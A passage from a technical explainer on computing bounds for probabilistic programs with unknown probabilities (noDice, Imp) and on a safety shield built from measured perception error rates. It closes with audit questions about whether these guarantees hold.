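| Packet forwarding, 10,000 rounds | 67 s | 0.08 s | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Contract signing, largest instance | 234 s | 0.33 s | 2,000 | 500,000 |

noDice tends to win if a model has many variables that partly make each other irrelevant. Storm wins if a few variables describe the whole state, as in packet forwarding, where the packet's status and the round number are enough. One medical network with many variables is an exception, since Storm handled it in about 5 seconds and noDice needed 161. Nearly all of noDice's time goes into building the diagrams, so adding nondeterministic flips costs little. In the worst case, though, a diagram grows exponentially with the number of flips. Programs also have to be free of unbounded loops.

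### Imp: one diagram and three ways to use it

Imp, Liell-Cock and Staton's Haskell library, also compiles programs to binary decision diagrams. A named unknown becomes a variable, as a coin flip does, but its weight is left unspecified. If the name occurs in two branches, both use the same variable. Given the weights, a single pass through the diagram computes a probability by adding the results of the two branches at each test, each multiplied by its weight.

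*Exact enumeration* runs one pass for each combination of true and false values for the unknowns. With k names this takes 2ᵏ passes. Liell-Cock and Staton test it on Ellsberg urns with up to 15 colours. The 15-colour urn has 13 names and so needs 8,192 passes. They note that tight bounds are hard to compute in general, so no method can avoid this growth on every program. Unlike noDice, Imp can test the variables in any order, because the unknowns are fixed before each pass. For the program with x and y, the two passes give 2/3 and 0. For the robot, enumeration with two names gives £1.17. If the second move has a different name for each position, enumeration takes eight passes and gives £1.26.

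*Gradient search* treats each unknown as a probability between 0 and 1. It starts them all at ½, computes how the expected score changes with each one, and moves them in the direction that raises or lowers the score. Each step needs only one pass, but the search can stop away from the optimum. For the robot, starting both unknowns at ½ makes both chances of success 0.75. The slope of 1.5p + 1.5q − 2pq is 1.5 − 2q with respect to p and 1.5 − 2p with respect to q, so at 0.75 both slopes are zero and, in exact arithmetic, the search never moves. It returns £1.125, which is below the true maximum of £1.17, so it is unsound as an upper bound. The search can find £1.17 if p and q start at even slightly different values, and Liell-Cock and Staton recommend random restarts. On their urn example, the method stays accurate only up to nine colours.

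An example in their paper also fails a check by hand. A second robot moves forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and if it doesn't, it moves back with a probability between 0 and 0.2. Crossing scores 10, stopping in the middle scores −10, and gradient search gives a smallest expected score of 4.5. But the ranges allow a robot that moves forward with probability 0.5 at every step and otherwise stays put. It crosses with probability 0.25 and ends in the middle with probability 0.5, so its expected score is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The printed result probably comes from a different scoring rule. One permitted behaviour that violates a claimed bound refutes it, so this is a quick way to test any tool's output.

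*Interval bounds* come from the fast, sound but sometimes loose method described earlier, which replaces each weight with a range. Besides losing the connection between two uses of a name, the method does not require the weights for "true" and "false" to add up to 1. In Imp, a move that succeeds with probability 0.6 to 0.9 is an unknown choice between two coins. By the paper's rules, the lower end is 0 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.9 = 0 and the upper end is 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5, so the bound is uninformative even for one move. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest using this method for a quick first look, before those that need more computation.

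### A shield built from measured error rates

Both tools take the limits on each probability as given, whereas Scarbro and Mangal estimate them from data. They study agents that perceive the world through a neural network, such as an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A *shield* is a filter that blocks an agent's proposed action if it may be unsafe. Scarbro and Mangal start with a shield that would work if the agent knew its true state, and adapt it for an agent that doesn't.

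From labelled examples, they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each reading in each state. As the agent moves, the shield keeps an upper and a lower limit on the probability of being in each state. Suppose the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise the agent is in state 2. The network now gives a reading that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The updated probability of state 1 is lowest when the reading favours state 1 least:

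0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

The same calculation gives a highest value of about 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 is therefore safe with probability at least 0.54, so a shield with a threshold β of 0.6 blocks it. In larger models the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to store, so linear programs compute a simpler set that contains it. The shield also lets the error rates change within their intervals at every step, which can only enlarge the set.

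Suppose every action the original shield permits keeps the system safe with probability at least γ (not a discount factor here). Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if the true error rates lie in the intervals, the agent then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ.

They compared this shield with one that uses point estimates of the error rates, and with one that samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all. Each result comes from 200 simulated runs, using the threshold that gave the fewest failures. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action.

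| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Enclosing set | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing | Point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Enclosing set | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Point estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Sampled beliefs | 8% | 86% | 6% |

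The enclosing set has the fewest failures in both tasks, but in the obstacle task this is mostly because it stops the agent. The enclosing set was also too slow for the other two tasks, which have 82 and 344 states. The proven bound is far below the simulated rate of avoiding failure. In these models γ is 1, so with β = 0.95 and 20 steps the guarantee for taxiing is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, while 66% of the simulated runs avoided failure. To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9995, and a shield that strict might block nearly every action.

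### Questions for an audit

A bound from one of these tools is guaranteed only if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 readings, so it has 256 intervals. Scarbro and Mangal add up the chances that each interval is wrong, so to be 95% confident in all of them at once, each can have a chance of only about 0.0002. Their experiments use a significance level of 0.05. If that applies to each interval separately, the sum is 12.8, and a sum above 1 gives no guarantee. The intervals also account only for the limited amount of data, so the true rates may lie outside them if fog changes the camera's error rates after the engineers have collected their examples. The guarantee also assumes that the probabilities of the aircraft's movements are exactly right.

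An auditor also needs to know what each nondeterministic choice can depend on. To test whether this affects the bound, the auditor can move a choice to before a coin flip and recompute the bound. The question can be left open if the bound stays the same. If it changes, as it did from 1 to 2/3 for the program with x and y, someone has to show that the real choice can't depend on the coin flip.

Shared names need a similar test, in which the engineer gives every occurrence its own name and recomputes the bound. The robot meets a budget of £1.20 even with a separate unknown for each move, so the engineer doesn't need to know whether the two chances are equal. For a budget of £1.15, the bound with separate unknowns is too weak, so the engineer needs evidence that the bias is fixed and a calculation that covers the interior of its range.

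Finally, the auditor should find out whether the number is an outer bound or the result of a search. Exact enumeration and interval arithmetic cover every case in the model. noDice does too, up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which the auditor should add to the result before comparing it with a requirement. Gradient search reports only the worst case it has found, as do the "adversarial" tests of the shield, which simulate a limited number of candidate error rates. At β = 0.85, the taxiing agent failed in 35% of runs under the error rates that this search selected, but in 43.5% under error rates drawn at random.
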